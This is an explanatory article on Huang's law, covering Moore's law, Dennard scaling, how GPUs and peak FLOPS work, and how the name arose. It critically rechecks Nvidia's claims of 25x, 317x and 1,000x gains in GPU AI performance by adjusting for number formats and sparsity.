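# Huang's law: the origin, meaning and predictive value of a claim about GPU performance in AI

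## Moore's law, chip speed and the arithmetic of doubling

Huang's law is the claim that graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the world's artificial intelligence work, are improving at that work much faster than Moore's law would suggest. In its best-known wording, AI chips more than double in performance every two years. The name comes from Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which designs most of these chips, and echoes Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Transistors are the tiny electrical switches that make up digital circuits. More transistors do not automatically make a chip faster, and much of the confusion around Huang's law comes from assuming that they do.

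### Moore's forecast

In 1965 Gordon Moore ran the research laboratories of Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of integrated circuits, which carry many electronic components on one piece of silicon. He asked how many components a manufacturer should put on a chip to minimize the cost of each. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package more thinly, but fewer of the finished chips work, so past some point the cost per component rises again. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) put the cheapest number of components at 50 for that year and expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970. The cheapest number had roughly doubled every year, and Moore saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, which gave 65,000 components by 1975.

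Moore based his forecast on little evidence. In *The End of Moore's Law*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks counts only four real data points on Moore's graph: 8, 16, 32 and 64 components for the years 1962 to 1965. The forecast of 65,536 components comes from doubling 64 ten more times. Brooks also explains that to fit twice as many components on the same area, a manufacturer has to shrink each side of a component to 71% of its former length, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about one half.

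Ten years later, Moore (1975) reported in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* that the forecast had held, with complexity still doubling about once a year. He then broke the growth into its causes to judge whether it could last. By the annual doubling rule, the number of components had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, or 640 together. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "device and circuit cleverness", meaning layouts that wasted less surface on wiring and gaps between components.

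Cleverer design had contributed more than either larger chips or thinner lines, but there was little room left for improvement. The densest memory chip already packed its components almost as tightly as anyone could, so Moore allowed at most another factor of four from better packing. Because only the other two sources of growth would remain, he forecast that the doubling would slow to roughly every two years by the end of the decade. People now call this version Moore's law, usually with transistors in place of components.

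Moore's law describes how many parts fit on a chip. The Chip Letter, a newsletter on computing hardware, stresses that it does not predict performance. For about three decades, few people needed to make this distinction, because a second regularity made transistors faster as they shrank.

### Dennard scaling and its failure

Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, showed how to shrink the MOSFET, the standard transistor of digital chips, so that each generation of chips could fit twice as many into the same area and run them faster without getting hotter. Their method divides the voltages and every dimension of the transistor, including the thickness of its insulating layer, by a factor κ. It multiplies the concentration of the impurities that give the silicon its electrical properties by the same factor.

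The electric field inside the device then stays the same, so the current falls by a factor of κ, as does the capacitance, the amount of charge a circuit must move for each volt of a switching step. The circuit's switching time therefore also falls by a factor of κ. Power is voltage times current, so each circuit's power falls by a factor of κ². Its area falls by the same factor, so the power per square millimetre does not change.

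Shrinking transistors by a factor of κ = 1.41 doubles the number that fit on a chip. The chip then has twice as many switches, each 1.41 times as fast, and gives off the same heat as before. Dennard and colleagues tested the rule with κ = 5, on transistors with insulating layers 1,000 and 200 ångströms thick. The electrical curves of the two devices matched closely once the smaller one's were rescaled by five.

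A transistor turns on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold. Below the threshold a little current still leaks through, and the leakage depends exponentially on the voltage. The 1974 paper noted that the steepness of this dependence stays the same however small the transistor is. Each cut in the threshold therefore multiplies the leakage.

For a long time the leakage was too small to matter. But Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006), in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, found that it had become a significant part of total power in fast chips running at 1 to 1.2 volts. Lowering the voltages further would have raised the power needed for a given performance. If dimensions keep shrinking and speed keeps rising as before while the voltage stays the same, power per unit of area grows with the square of the scaling factor, doubling in one generation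 and quadrupling in two.

The Chip Letter dates the end of Dennard scaling to around 2006. Transistor counts kept rising after that, but the speed of a conventional processor on a single stream of instructions did not keep pace. Chip designers could no longer make all the transistors switch faster without overheating the chip, so they had to use more of them at the same time.

### What a GPU does

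GPUs suit that situation well. Engineers first designed them to draw images, a job that applies the same small calculation to a great many points. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes a modern GPU as many groups of simple processing cores, in which the cores within a group carry out one instruction on many pieces of data at every tick of the chip's clock. A GPU is better than an ordinary processor core at running thousands of similar, independent steps, but much worse at a long chain of varied steps that each depend on the last.

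Neural networks, the systems behind nearly all current AI, consist mostly of such steps. A layer of a network takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results. It repeats this with different weights for each number it puts out. Processing many lists at once amounts to multiplying one table of numbers, or matrix, by another. Each entry in the answer comes from one row and one column and doesn't depend on any other entry.

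Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes about 2mkn operations, since each of the m × n entries in the result needs k multiplications and about k additions. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) counts only these matrix multiplications when it calculates the number of operations in a transformer, the network design behind large language models. *Empowering Vector Architectures for ML* (2025) puts their share of a language model's running time at over 80%, so a chip designer can speed up most of the model's work by speeding up matrix multiplication alone.

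### FLOPS and peak performance

The usual unit of chip speed is FLOPS, floating-point operations per second. (Floating-point numbers work like scientific notation, with some digits and an exponent that places the decimal point.) A teraFLOPS is a trillion operations per second, and a petaFLOPS is a thousand trillion. Multiplying two matrices, each with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, takes about 137 billion operations, so a chip running at 1,000 teraFLOPS would need about a seventh of a millisecond.

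The figure in a specification is peak performance, the highest speed the chip could reach in theory. It can be calculated without running a program, by multiplying the number of arithmetic units by the operations each can do per clock tick and the number of ticks per second. An imaginary chip with 500 units, each doing 128 operations per tick at 1.5 billion ticks per second, has a peak of 96 teraFLOPS.

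Real programs fall short of a chip's claimed peak speed. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* (Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), reports that two recent Nvidia GPUs, the H100 and the B200, usually reach only 80–85% of their claimed peak. Those figures apply when data arrive fast enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. An H100 can do about 300 16-bit operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its main memory. Large matrix multiplications reuse each number often enough to keep the units busy. But multiplying two long lists of 16-bit numbers item by item and adding up the products takes only half an operation per byte, so memory speed limits the chip to less than 2 teraFLOPS.

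Peak performance is still a reasonable measure to track over decades because it exists for every chip. But some chips have more than one peak figure, so the measure is only consistent if the figures compared are of the same kind.

### One chip, several speeds

A chip can store a number in 64 bits, 32, 16, 8 or even 4. Engineers abbreviate these number formats as FP64, FP32, INT8 and so on, where FP stands for floating point and INT for integer, or whole number. Fewer bits make the numbers coarser, and a 4-bit format has only sixteen possible values. But the circuit that multiplies them needs fewer transistors, so more such circuits fit on the chip, and each number takes up less memory. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. AI chips could gain speed this way because neural networks work with far fewer bits than the 64 that scientific simulations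 often need.

Tensor Cores improve performance in a different way, by doing more arithmetic per clock tick. An ordinary GPU core does one multiplication and one addition per tick. In 2017 Nvidia added units that multiply two 4 × 4 matrices and add a third, doing 64 multiplications and 64 additions per tick. Later generations handle larger matrices and more number formats.

Structured sparsity, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, saves time by skipping multiplications by zero. If at least two of every four neighbouring values in a matrix are zero, the Tensor Core skips two of the four and finishes in half the time, so the quoted peak speed doubles. A program benefits only if someone has first arranged the network's weights to fit this pattern.

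The H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022, shows what these choices do to a specification. The middle column below gives the peak speeds that Nvidia (2023) printed on the datasheet for the fastest single-GPU version. The right-hand column removes the doubling for sparsity where the datasheet includes it. (TF32, despite its name, uses only 19 bits.)

| Number format and unit | Peak on the datasheet (teraFLOPS) | Peak without sparsity (teraFLOPS) |
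|---|---|---|
| FP64, ordinary cores | 34 | 34 |
| FP32, ordinary cores | 67 | 67 |
| TF32, Tensor Cores | 989 | about 495 |
| FP16, Tensor Cores | 1,979 | about 989 |
| FP8, Tensor Cores | 3,958 | 1,979 |

All of these numbers are correct, and they describe the same chip. The H100's sparse FP8 figure is 59 times its FP32 figure. Comparing an old chip's speed in one format with a new chip's speed in another mixes this kind of gap with real improvement in the hardware. A like-for-like comparison uses the same number format and treatment of sparsity for both chips.

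The gap in peak speed between number formats has since widened. For the newest GPU on its HGX server platform, Nvidia gives preliminary peaks of 4 petaFLOPS in 16-bit formats, 17.5 in FP8 and 35 in its own 4-bit format, or 50 with sparsity. Going from 16 bits to 8 raises this GPU's peak more than fourfold, so the rule that halving the bits doubles the speed is only approximate.

### Growth rates and doubling times

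Claims about chip progress come in several forms: so many times faster over so many years, a percentage per year, or a doubling time. Two formulas convert between them. Suppose performance grows by a factor F over T years at a steady rate. Then

annual growth factor = F^(1/T)

doubling time = T × ln 2 / ln F

where ln is the natural logarithm. The first formula asks which number, multiplied by itself T times, gives F. The second asks how long that yearly multiplication takes to reach 2.

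A doubling every two years means F = 2 and T = 2, so the annual growth factor is the square root of 2, or about 1.41, which is growth of 41% a year. Growth of 50% a year would give a factor of 2.25 over two years. Ten years hold five two-year doublings, for a total of 2⁵ = 32. A doubling every year fits ten doublings into the same decade, for a total of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If two chip lines start at the same speed, the one that doubles every year will be 32 times as fast as the other after ten years. Hennessy (2019), in *The End of Moore's Law, CPUs (as we know them)*, estimates that microprocessors improved at close to the slower rate, by a factor of about 1.4 a year, for more than 40 years, which compounds to roughly a millionfold.

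When several causes act together, their factors multiply, and so do their annual growth factors. Moore's 1975 breakdown makes a good exercise, with T = 16 years:

| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Total factor | Annual growth factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 1.21 | 3.7 years |
| Finer lines | 32 | 1.24 | 3.2 years |
| Cleverness | about 100 | 1.33 | 2.4 years |
| All three | about 65,000 | 2.00 | 1.0 year |

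Without the contribution from cleverness, the remaining growth is a factor of 640, or 1.50 times a year, which means doubling every 1.7 years. Moore rounded this slightly cautiously to about two years in his revised forecast. Growth slowed because cleverness, one of the three sources of what had looked like a single smooth trend, was running out.

Both formulas use only the first and last points of a record, so an unusually good or bad chip at either end distorts the result. Del Sozzo and colleagues instead fit a straight line to the natural logarithm of performance over time, using every chip in their data. If the line rises by β per year, the annual growth factor is e^β and the doubling time is ln 2 / β years. This method still assumes a constant growth rate over the whole period.

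A formula cannot correct for a badly chosen F. The 59-fold gap between figures in the H100's datasheet equals almost six doublings, or nearly twelve years of progress at a doubling every two years.

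## How the name arose between 2018 and 2020

Huang's law began as a claim that GPUs had become 25 times faster at scientific simulations in five years. Huang made the claim on 27 March 2018 at GTC, Nvidia's developer conference, and a journalist named it Huang's law within a week. In 2020 another journalist restated it as a law about AI chips. Nvidia then adopted the name and raised the claimed rate to a doubling every year.

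### Nvidia's argument before 2018

Nvidia had earlier made a more modest case for GPUs, that they could keep improving at the pace once set by central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. Slides for an Nvidia keynote of about 2017 plot forty years of CPU data. They show that the speed of a CPU on a single stream of instructions grew by a factor of 1.5 a year and later by only 1.1. A line for GPU computing continues at 1.5 a year.

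Huang occasionally called the growth in GPU speed "Hyper Moore's Law", according to an ExtremeTech report relayed by APH Networks in *Nvidia's CEO Declares Moore's Law Dead*. In June 2017, *Nvidia CEO Says Moore's Law Is Dead* (Patterson, 2017) described Huang as the first head of a major chip company to say what academics had suggested for some time. The argument suited Nvidia whether or not it was right, since customers who believe that CPUs have stalled have a good reason to buy GPUs.

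### The "supercharged law"

Just before the 2018 keynote, Ian Buck, who ran Nvidia's accelerated computing business, told reporters that an Nvidia GPU had been four times as fast as a comparable CPU in 2006 and was now 20 times as fast, according to BigDATAwire's *Nvidia Riding High as GPU Workloads and Capabilities Soar* (2018). Buck put the progress at 1.7 times a year, "clearly outstripping Moore's law". An increase from 4 to 20 times in twelve years is only 14% a year, so the 1.7 figure makes sense only if it also counts CPU improvements over the same period.

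Nvidia's share price had risen 1,900% in five years, according to BigDATAwire, and investors had as much reason as customers to care how long GPUs would keep improving. Nvidia posted the slides, audio and video of Huang's *GTC 2018 Keynote* (2018) on its investor relations site.

In the keynote, part of which The Chip Letter transcribes, Huang praised Moore's law for compounding to a tenfold gain every five years. He said Nvidia's GPUs had made "these molecular dynamics simulations" 25 times faster in the last five years. These simulations calculate how the atoms in a substance push and pull one another in tiny steps of time. "There's a new law going on," he said, "it's a supercharged law."

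A doubling every 18 months, a popular version of Moore's law, gives a tenfold increase in five years. Moore's own 1975 forecast was slower and gives less than a sixfold increase over the same period, so Huang had used a stricter benchmark than he needed to.

A chart in Nvidia's slide deck about the conference shows the comparison, with lines for GPU-accelerated computing, Moore's law and CPUs between 2013 and 2018. A note lists the programs whose speed Nvidia measured: Amber, CHROMA, GTC, LAMMPS, MILC, NAMD, Quantum Espresso and SPECFEM3D. All eight are scientific simulation codes, and none is a neural network. Amber, LAMMPS and NAMD simulate molecular dynamics. CHROMA and MILC calculate how quarks behave, Quantum Espresso calculates the electronic structure of materials, and SPECFEM3D simulates seismic waves in the Earth. GTC, which is unrelated to the conference with the same initials,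 models turbulence in the plasma of fusion reactors.

The 25 also included gains from outside the chip. Nvidia described a law that starts with the GPU and continues through system design, system software, algorithms and applications, using almost the same words beside the chart and in its brochure of that year. Because Nvidia had timed whole programs, a rewrite that made Amber run better on a GPU counted toward the total, though it would not have affected a comparison of peak performance.

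Science was a natural choice of example because supercomputing centres were important customers. Buck expected GPUs to supply half of the computing power of the world's 50 fastest supercomputers. Heney (2018), in *Power of AI is on display at GPU Technology Conference*, lists the research computations Huang presented on stage. A study of lithium-ion batteries had taken 7 days on the Titan supercomputer, a study of the structure of HIV had taken 16 days on another machine, and a climate simulation detailed enough to show clouds had taken 840 days on a third. Huang promised that a future GPU-accelerated computer would cut each of these to a day.

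Huang's figure for AI was much larger. Fudzilla's *Move over Moore's Law* (2018) reports a 500-fold reduction in the time needed to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the boom in deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) in 2012. Training had taken six days on two of Nvidia's GTX 580 GPUs and now took 18 minutes on a DGX-2, a $399,000 server. But the DGX-2 had 16 GPUs, eight times as many, so the speedup per GPU was a factor of about 60, which is still well above 25.

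Some reporters almost immediately misstated what the 25 referred to. DataCenterNews reported that Nvidia had increased the power of supercomputers 25-fold. It also said that Moore's law allowed for at most a fivefold gain in ten years, but the gain would be at least thirtyfold under either version of the law.

### Perry's headline and Ramsundar's essay

Tekla Perry covered the conference for IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of a professional society of engineers, and her headline renamed the supercharged law Huang's law. Her summary of the article, *Move Over Moore's Law, Make Way For Huang's Law* (Perry, 2018), appeared on the technology forum Slashdot on 2 April 2018. In it she reported that Huang wanted people to count advances in architecture, memory, algorithms and the links between chips, as well as in the circuits. In the article, as quoted by The Chip Letter, Perry wrote that Huang "didn't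 call it Huang's Law". She guessed that he would leave that to others, since Gordon Moore hadn't named Moore's law either.

Perry had no commercial interest in GPUs, but all the evidence in her summary came from Nvidia. Slashdot readers were mostly unimpressed. One compared two of Nvidia's gaming cards and found 3.5 billion transistors in the 2013 model and 7.2 billion in the 2017 model, a doubling in four years rather than two. This is a fair point about Moore's law, but it doesn't rebut Huang's claim that speed had grown faster than the transistor count. Another reader recalled that Moore had written about cost and noticed that Huang seemed to have left prices out. This objection is stronger, because a buyer with a fixed budget gains little from a chip that is twice as fast at twice the price.

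A third reader thought "Huang's Observation" would be more accurate, because a scientific law is supposed to always hold. Fudzilla covered the name on 3 April, agreed that Huang had not used it himself, and doubted it would catch on.

Bharath Ramsundar, co-author of a book on deep learning, published the first long discussion of the idea a few days after Perry's article. In *The Advent of Huang's Law*, Ramsundar (2018) recalled hearing Huang make a similar case at Stanford a couple of years before. Ramsundar had not taken it seriously then, because Nvidia had "a very strong financial incentive" to make it, but had since come to accept it.

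Experience with deep learning software had changed Ramsundar's mind. Programmers no longer expected ordinary code to get faster by itself. But an older program written in TensorFlow, Google's software for building neural networks, tended to run faster on a new GPU with the latest version of TensorFlow, without any work by its author. Ramsundar also cited a more dramatic speedup, from a week to 22 minutes for training an image-recognition network, but conceded that the comparison was unfair because the faster run used more hardware and better algorithms.

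Ramsundar's version of the law, unlike Huang's, was mainly about deep learning and was not limited to Nvidia. The essay cites Google's AI chips, Microsoft's reprogrammable chips and even chips for mining cryptocurrency as signs of the same trend, in which designers gain speed by fitting the hardware to the task. Ramsundar expected this trend to drive computing for at least a decade, but acknowledged that there was little evidence. Ramsundar thought it too early even to hypothesize that Huang's law would be as influential as Moore's, and suspected that better designs could bring only limited gains without advances in the underlying physics.

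### The death of Moore's law as a sales argument

In his best-known statements over the next year, Huang talked about Moore's law and did not use Perry's phrase. Verdict reported that at Nvidia's conference in Munich in October 2018, he told journalists that Moore's law was dead and that its death was one of two forces controlling the computer industry. The other was AI, which he called the "automation of automation".

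In January 2019, at CES, the electronics trade show in Las Vegas, Huang said that Moore's law had once meant a hundredfold gain every decade. He said growth had since slowed to a few percent a year and might amount to no more than a doubling over the next ten years (Toulas, *Nvidia's CEO Says Moore's Law is Dead in CES 2019*).

Huang can only have meant the speed of CPUs, since transistor counts were still growing quickly, including at Nvidia. The company's largest GPU had 21 billion transistors in 2017. Its H100 of 2022 had 80 billion, according to BigDATAwire's *Nvidia CEO Touts a 'Million X' Speedup in AI* (2022). That is growth of about 31% a year, which is slower than doubling every two years.

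Others in the industry took the announcement calmly. Arm, a British company that designs processors for other firms to build, responded with a blog post, *Moore's Law Ending?*, about the views of Rob Aitken, one of its senior engineers. The post said Huang had only stated publicly what most people in the industry already accepted.

Nvidia's sales material also promoted a successor to Moore's law. A product page of about 2019, *High Performance Computing*, advertises a "supercharged law to replace Moore's law" and states that one GPU server does the work of dozens of ordinary ones. Anthony Robbins of Nvidia gave a presentation for government customers, apparently in late 2018, titled *Accelerated AI Shaping the Future of Government with Artificial Intelligence*. It included a graph of GPU and CPU performance headed "Beyond Moore's Law — 1000X every 10 years". That is a faster rate than the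 keynote's 25-fold gain in five years, which would compound to 625-fold in ten.

### Mims's column and the bid for Arm

In September 2020 Nvidia announced that it would buy Arm for $40 billion. A few days later Christopher Mims, a technology columnist at the Wall Street Journal, argued that a new law explained the purchase. "I call it Huang's Law," he wrote, in a passage that The Chip Letter quotes, and he defined it as the performance of AI chips more than doubling every two years. Most later accounts start from this two-year version.

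The column was about AI rather than scientific simulation, and it used new evidence. Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told Mims that the company's chips had become 317 times as fast between November 2012 and May 2020 at "an important class of AI calculations". Mims calculated that this was more than a doubling every year, a much faster rate than the one in the column's definition of the law.

ETCentric's *With Arm Purchase, Nvidia May Dominate AI Edge Computing* (2020) summarizes how Mims tied the law to Nvidia's takeover of Arm. In his account, the law would drive improvement in the "Internet of Things", the cars, factory machines and household devices that carry chips and connect to a network, as Moore's law had done for computers. Arm's designs were already in many of these devices, so the takeover would leave Nvidia well placed to put AI into them.

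Mims wrote as an outsider, but the people he quoted on the strength of the trend worked for the companies in the deal. Dally worked for Nvidia, and Steve Roddy was a marketing executive at Arm, which Nvidia was trying to buy. Roddy was the more cautious of the two and thought Huang's law could falter within a decade. The passages of the column that The Chip Letter reproduces include no check of the 317 figure by anyone independent of the deal. Joel Hruska of ExtremeTech published a rebuttal of the whole idea within days of the column.

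Nvidia abandoned the takeover in 2022 after regulators objected, but people continued to use the name that the deal had made famous.

### Who coined the name

Accounts of the name's origin disagree. The blurb for The Wall Street Journal's *Why Huang's Law Is the New Moore's Law*, a podcast about the column, introduces a new law that Mims is "calling Huang's Law", implying that the name was new. ETCentric also credited the Journal, and HotHardware's *Advancing AI And 'Huang's Law' Could Be Why NVIDIA Moved To Acquire Arm* treated the law as a recent proposal. Three years later, HotHardware's *You've Heard Of Moore's Law For CPUs* said that Dally "proposed" the law at a conference in 2023.

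Perry used the name first, in a headline that was in circulation on 2 April 2018, nearly two and a half years before the Journal's column. Ramsundar credited IEEE Spectrum with the name that April. In *Heeding Huang's Law*, a 2023 post on Nvidia's blog, Merritt also wrote that IEEE Spectrum was the first to use the name and that the Journal's column popularized it.

Mims may still have come up with the phrase independently, as it is an obvious one for anybody who has heard of Moore's law. The column certainly added a definition. Huang had offered a single comparison and Perry had supplied a headline, but nobody had attached a doubling time to the name until 2020.

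### Nvidia adopts the name

Three months later, in December 2020, Dally gave the keynote at an online Nvidia event for China. Merritt's *NVIDIA Chief Scientist Highlights New AI Research in GTC Keynote* gave a different doubling time, describing Huang's law as the prediction that GPUs will double AI performance every year. Dally called it "the metric that matters" and expected it to continue "for the foreseeable future".

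Besides having a different rate, Dally's one-year version was a forecast, whereas Mims had described past gains and allowed that they might soon end. It was also narrower, because Dally's slide showed GPU performance on inference, which means running a trained neural network. Inference generally tolerates less precise number formats than training does, so chip designers have more ways to make it faster.

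Dally also treated the law as a goal for his staff. Merritt introduces three projects as examples of how Nvidia's 200 researchers were working to "stoke" it:

- A tool called MAGNet had generated a design for an inference chip that, in simulation, was more than ten times as energy-efficient as commercial chips.
- Researchers were developing optical links to replace the electrical connections between GPUs, which Dally expected to reach their limit after one or two more doublings in speed.
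- A programming system called Legate let developers write a program for one GPU and run it on thousands.

Only MAGNet concerns the speed of a single chip. The other two projects make it easier to use many chips together, which a law about the performance of "GPUs" may or may not cover.

Moore's law had also become a goal. The Chip Letter points out that chip companies planned around it and so helped to make it come true. But competing firms across the industry used Moore's law to coordinate, while Huang's law was a target that one company set for its own products. The scientist who predicted that Nvidia would meet this target also ran the research meant to achieve it, and he worked for Huang, after whom the law was named.

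### Later uses

Dally returned to the subject in 2023 at Hot Chips, an annual conference of chip engineers. He credited his team, by then more than 300 people, with helping to make a single GPU 1,000 times as fast at inference over a decade. HotHardware reports that the comparison ran from the K20X, a GPU of the early 2010s, to the H100. Robbins had put the same number at the top of a sales slide five years earlier, but Dally broke it down by cause and attributed only a small part to better manufacturing. The press still relied on Nvidia for the total, which Tom's Hardware called a claim in *Nvidia Outlines Jensen 'Huang's Law' of Computing*.

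Huang himself has tended to use other slogans. When he introduced the H100 in March 2022, his theme was a "million X" speedup in AI that would transform biology and chemistry. In January 2025 he told TechCrunch that "our systems are progressing way faster than Moore's Law". OODA Loop relayed the remark under the headline *Nvidia CEO says his AI chips are improving faster than Moore's Law*, but the two statements are not equivalent, because a system can contain any number of chips. In March 2025, according to Nvidia's *GTC 2025* (2025), he claimed that Blackwell, the company's new generation of GPUs, delivered 40 times the performance of its predecessor, Hopper.

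At CES in 2026, a journalist asked Huang whether players of video games would ever again see a big jump in shader power, the speed at which a GPU does conventional graphics. Club386's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told me how AI will dominate PC gaming* reports his answer that Moore's law has ended. In 2018 he had treated the end of Moore's law as a problem for CPUs that GPUs could get around, but now he also used it to explain slow progress in graphics, the job GPUs were first designed to do.

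The label has spread beyond chipmakers. In February 2026 the American arm of MUFG, a Japanese bank, sent out a chart of the day titled *Huang's Law Replaces Moore's Law Using Software on a Chip*. MUFG puts Nvidia's performance gain at more than 1,000 times in a decade, compared with 30 times under Moore's law. It attributes the difference to an architecture that includes software, algorithms and the clustering of many GPUs. That is close to Huang's 2018 description and much broader than Dally's thousandfold gain, which was for a single chip.

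MUFG's chart used a slower rate for Moore's law than Huang had used in his keynote. Huang's rate was tenfold every five years, or 100-fold in a decade. The bank's was 30-fold in a decade, which corresponds to a doubling every two years. The bank's thousandfold gain is therefore 33 times the Moore's law gain on the chart, but would have been 10 times the gain at Huang's rate.

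## What the law claims: versions and growth rates

At least six claims about the growth of chip performance share the name Huang's law. They differ in subject, period and metric, and they imply annual growth factors from 1.41 to about 2.4.

| Claim and date | Subject | Period | Metric | Annual growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 times in five years (March 2018) | Nvidia GPUs running scientific simulations | 2013 to 2018 | Measured speed of whole programs | 1.90 |
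| More than double every two years (September 2020) | AI chips from any maker | None given | "Performance", undefined | Above 1.41 |
| 317 times (September 2020) | A single Nvidia GPU, AI inference | November 2012 to May 2020 | Peak performance, changing number formats | 2.16 |
| Double every year (December 2020) | GPUs, AI inference | Since 2012 and into the future | Peak performance, changing number formats | 2.00 |
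| 1,000 times in ten years (2023) | A single Nvidia GPU, AI inference | 2012 to 2022 | Peak performance, changing number formats | 2.00 |
| 1,000 times in eight years (2024) | A single Nvidia GPU, AI | 2016 to 2024 | Peak performance, changing number formats | About 2.4 |

Over ten years, the slowest of these rates compounds to a 32-fold increase and the fastest to more than 5,000-fold.

Most of the claims describe what Nvidia's chips had already done, so if the arithmetic is right, nothing that happens later can refute them. Only the one-year version began as a forecast, which could turn out wrong. HotHardware later restated the ten-year record as a forecast too, reporting that the law predicts a thousandfold gain every ten years. Mims's claim about AI chips is harder to classify because he wrote it in the present tense and gave no start or end date.

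Nvidia also gave a growth factor of 1.7 a year in 2018, but it doesn't match the period given with it. De Maesschalck (2018), in *NVIDIA*, reported Huang as saying that GPU computing power had grown 20-fold in less than a decade, or 1.7-fold a year. At 1.7-fold a year, 20-fold growth takes 5.6 years. If "less than a decade" means nine years, 20-fold growth works out to 1.39-fold a year, slightly slower than doubling every two years.

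The 20 may be Buck's figure from that March for the speed of a GPU relative to a CPU. It fits GPU growth by a factor of 1.7 a year only if CPUs improved by a factor of about 1.49 a year between 2006 and 2018. But Nvidia's slides give recent growth in single-threaded CPU performance as a factor of 1.1 a year. Extra cores would raise that figure somewhat. Without an explanation from Nvidia, the 1.7 is best left out of any estimate.

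### Mims's definition and his evidence

The best-known version of the law, that performance doubles every two years, is the weakest. At that rate, performance would have grown 13-fold from November 2012 to May 2020. Mims's evidence was a 317-fold gain over that period, about 24 times as much.

The gap may be justified, because Mims meant the law to cover a whole industry and a low threshold is sensible for such a broad claim. Climateer Invest's *Huang's Law Is the New Moore's Law* (2020), a blog post that reproduces much of the column, shows that he discussed Apple's phone chips and Arm's designs for small devices as well as Nvidia's GPUs. He had a long series of numbers only for Nvidia.

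But it also lets people defend the law with one growth rate and use it with another. Evidence that AI chips improve by 50% a year confirms Mims's definition but does not support the claim that performance doubles every year, although both claims are called Huang's law.

### How Nvidia arrived at 317

The chart behind the 317-fold gain appears in the slides of two later talks by Dally, *Logarithmic Numbers and Asynchronous Accumulators* (2021) and *Deep Learning Hardware* (2022). Its title is "Single-Chip Inference Performance - 317X in 8 years", and its vertical axis is in trillions of 8-bit integer operations per second. For *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Dally added the H100 and changed the figure in the title to a thousandfold gain in ten years.

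The slides also give specifications for most of the chips, so it is possible to check what each point on the chart measures.

| GPU | Year | Value on the chart (trillion operations per second) | What the value measures | Gain over the previous GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X | 2012 | 3.94 | FP32 | |
| M40 | 2015 | 6.84 | FP32 | 1.7 |
| P100 | 2016 | 21.2 | FP16 | 3.1 |
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | FP16, Tensor Cores | 5.9 |
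| Q8000 | 2018 | 261 | INT8, Tensor Cores | 2.1 |
| A100 | 2020 | 1,248 | INT8, Tensor Cores, with sparsity | 4.8 |
| H100 | 2022 | 4,000 | 8-bit, Tensor Cores, with sparsity | 3.2 |

Dividing the A100's 1,248 by the K20X's 3.94 gives 317. The specifications list the K20X at 3.95 teraFLOPS in FP32, and the A100 at 624 trillion INT8 operations per second, or 1,248 trillion with sparsity. Nvidia therefore divided an 8-bit speed that requires half the weights to be zero by a 32-bit speed that has no such requirement. The first four values are not 8-bit speeds, despite the axis label.

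Nvidia can reasonably defend this comparison. The chart uses the fastest way of running a neural network on each chip, and the K20X had no faster 8-bit mode. A customer whose network works well with 8-bit numbers and the required pattern of zeros gains this much in peak speed. Nvidia also didn't use its most flattering figure. The A100 can process 4-bit integers at 2,496 trillion operations per second with sparsity, which would have made the gain more than 630-fold.

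Still, a customer whose network needs the same precision as before gets a much smaller speedup. Taking out sparsity halves the gain to 158, and dividing by four for the move from 32 bits to 8 leaves about 40, or a factor of 1.63 a year. The slides support this estimate, since they list the A100 at 156 teraFLOPS without sparsity in TF32, which often replaces FP32 in AI work, and that is 40 times the speed of the K20X. This rate is comfortably faster than Mims's definition requires, but performance takes about 17 months to double rather than 12.

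The one-year version comes from the same chart. AIwire (2020) reported from Dally's December keynote that a gain of more than 300-fold over eight years meant performance was doubling each year. A 317-fold gain works out to an annual factor of 2.05 over the chart's round eight years, or 2.16 over Mims's exact months. Nvidia's annual doubling and Mims's 317 are therefore not independent evidence.

The thousandfold claim extends this series by one chip, and the annual growth rate it implies depends on how one counts the years. The ratio of 4,000 to 3.94 is 1,015, which is equivalent to doubling every year for ten years. The Chip Letter counts eleven years, from 2012 to 2023, and gets an annual growth factor of a little over 1.8.

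### From the P100 to the B200

In June 2024, at the Computex trade show in Taipei, Huang presented the steepest claim so far, a thousandfold gain in eight years. Del Sozzo and colleagues identify its endpoints as the P100 of 2016, at 19 teraFLOPS in FP16, and the B200 of 2024, at 20,000 teraFLOPS in FP4 with sparsity.

| Step | Gain | Annual growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 ÷ 19 | 1,053 | 2.39 |
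| Divide by 4 for the move from 16 bits to 4 | 263 | 2.01 |
| Divide by 2 for sparsity | 132 | 1.84 |

A 1,053-fold gain is about ten doublings. Narrower number formats account for two of them and sparsity for one, which leaves seven doublings in eight years.

The Next Platform's *Nvidia Unfolds GPU, Interconnect Roadmaps Out To 2027* (2024) adjusts for lower numerical precision and finds a 263-fold gain, just enough for annual doubling. Excluding the gain from sparsity as well puts growth below that rate, though not far below. The Decoder's *Nvidia's Blackwell can train GPT-4 in 10 days* (2024) attributes much of the gain to lower precision, which may overstate its contribution of two doublings out of ten.

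The remaining 132-fold gain falls to 117-fold if the P100 is rated at 21.3 teraFLOPS, as in Dally's slides, rather than 19. The two figures probably differ because Nvidia sold the P100 in more than one version. The B200 also has two pieces of silicon in one package, whereas the P100's processor was a single piece. Per piece of silicon, the 132-fold gain becomes 66-fold, or a factor of 1.69 a year.

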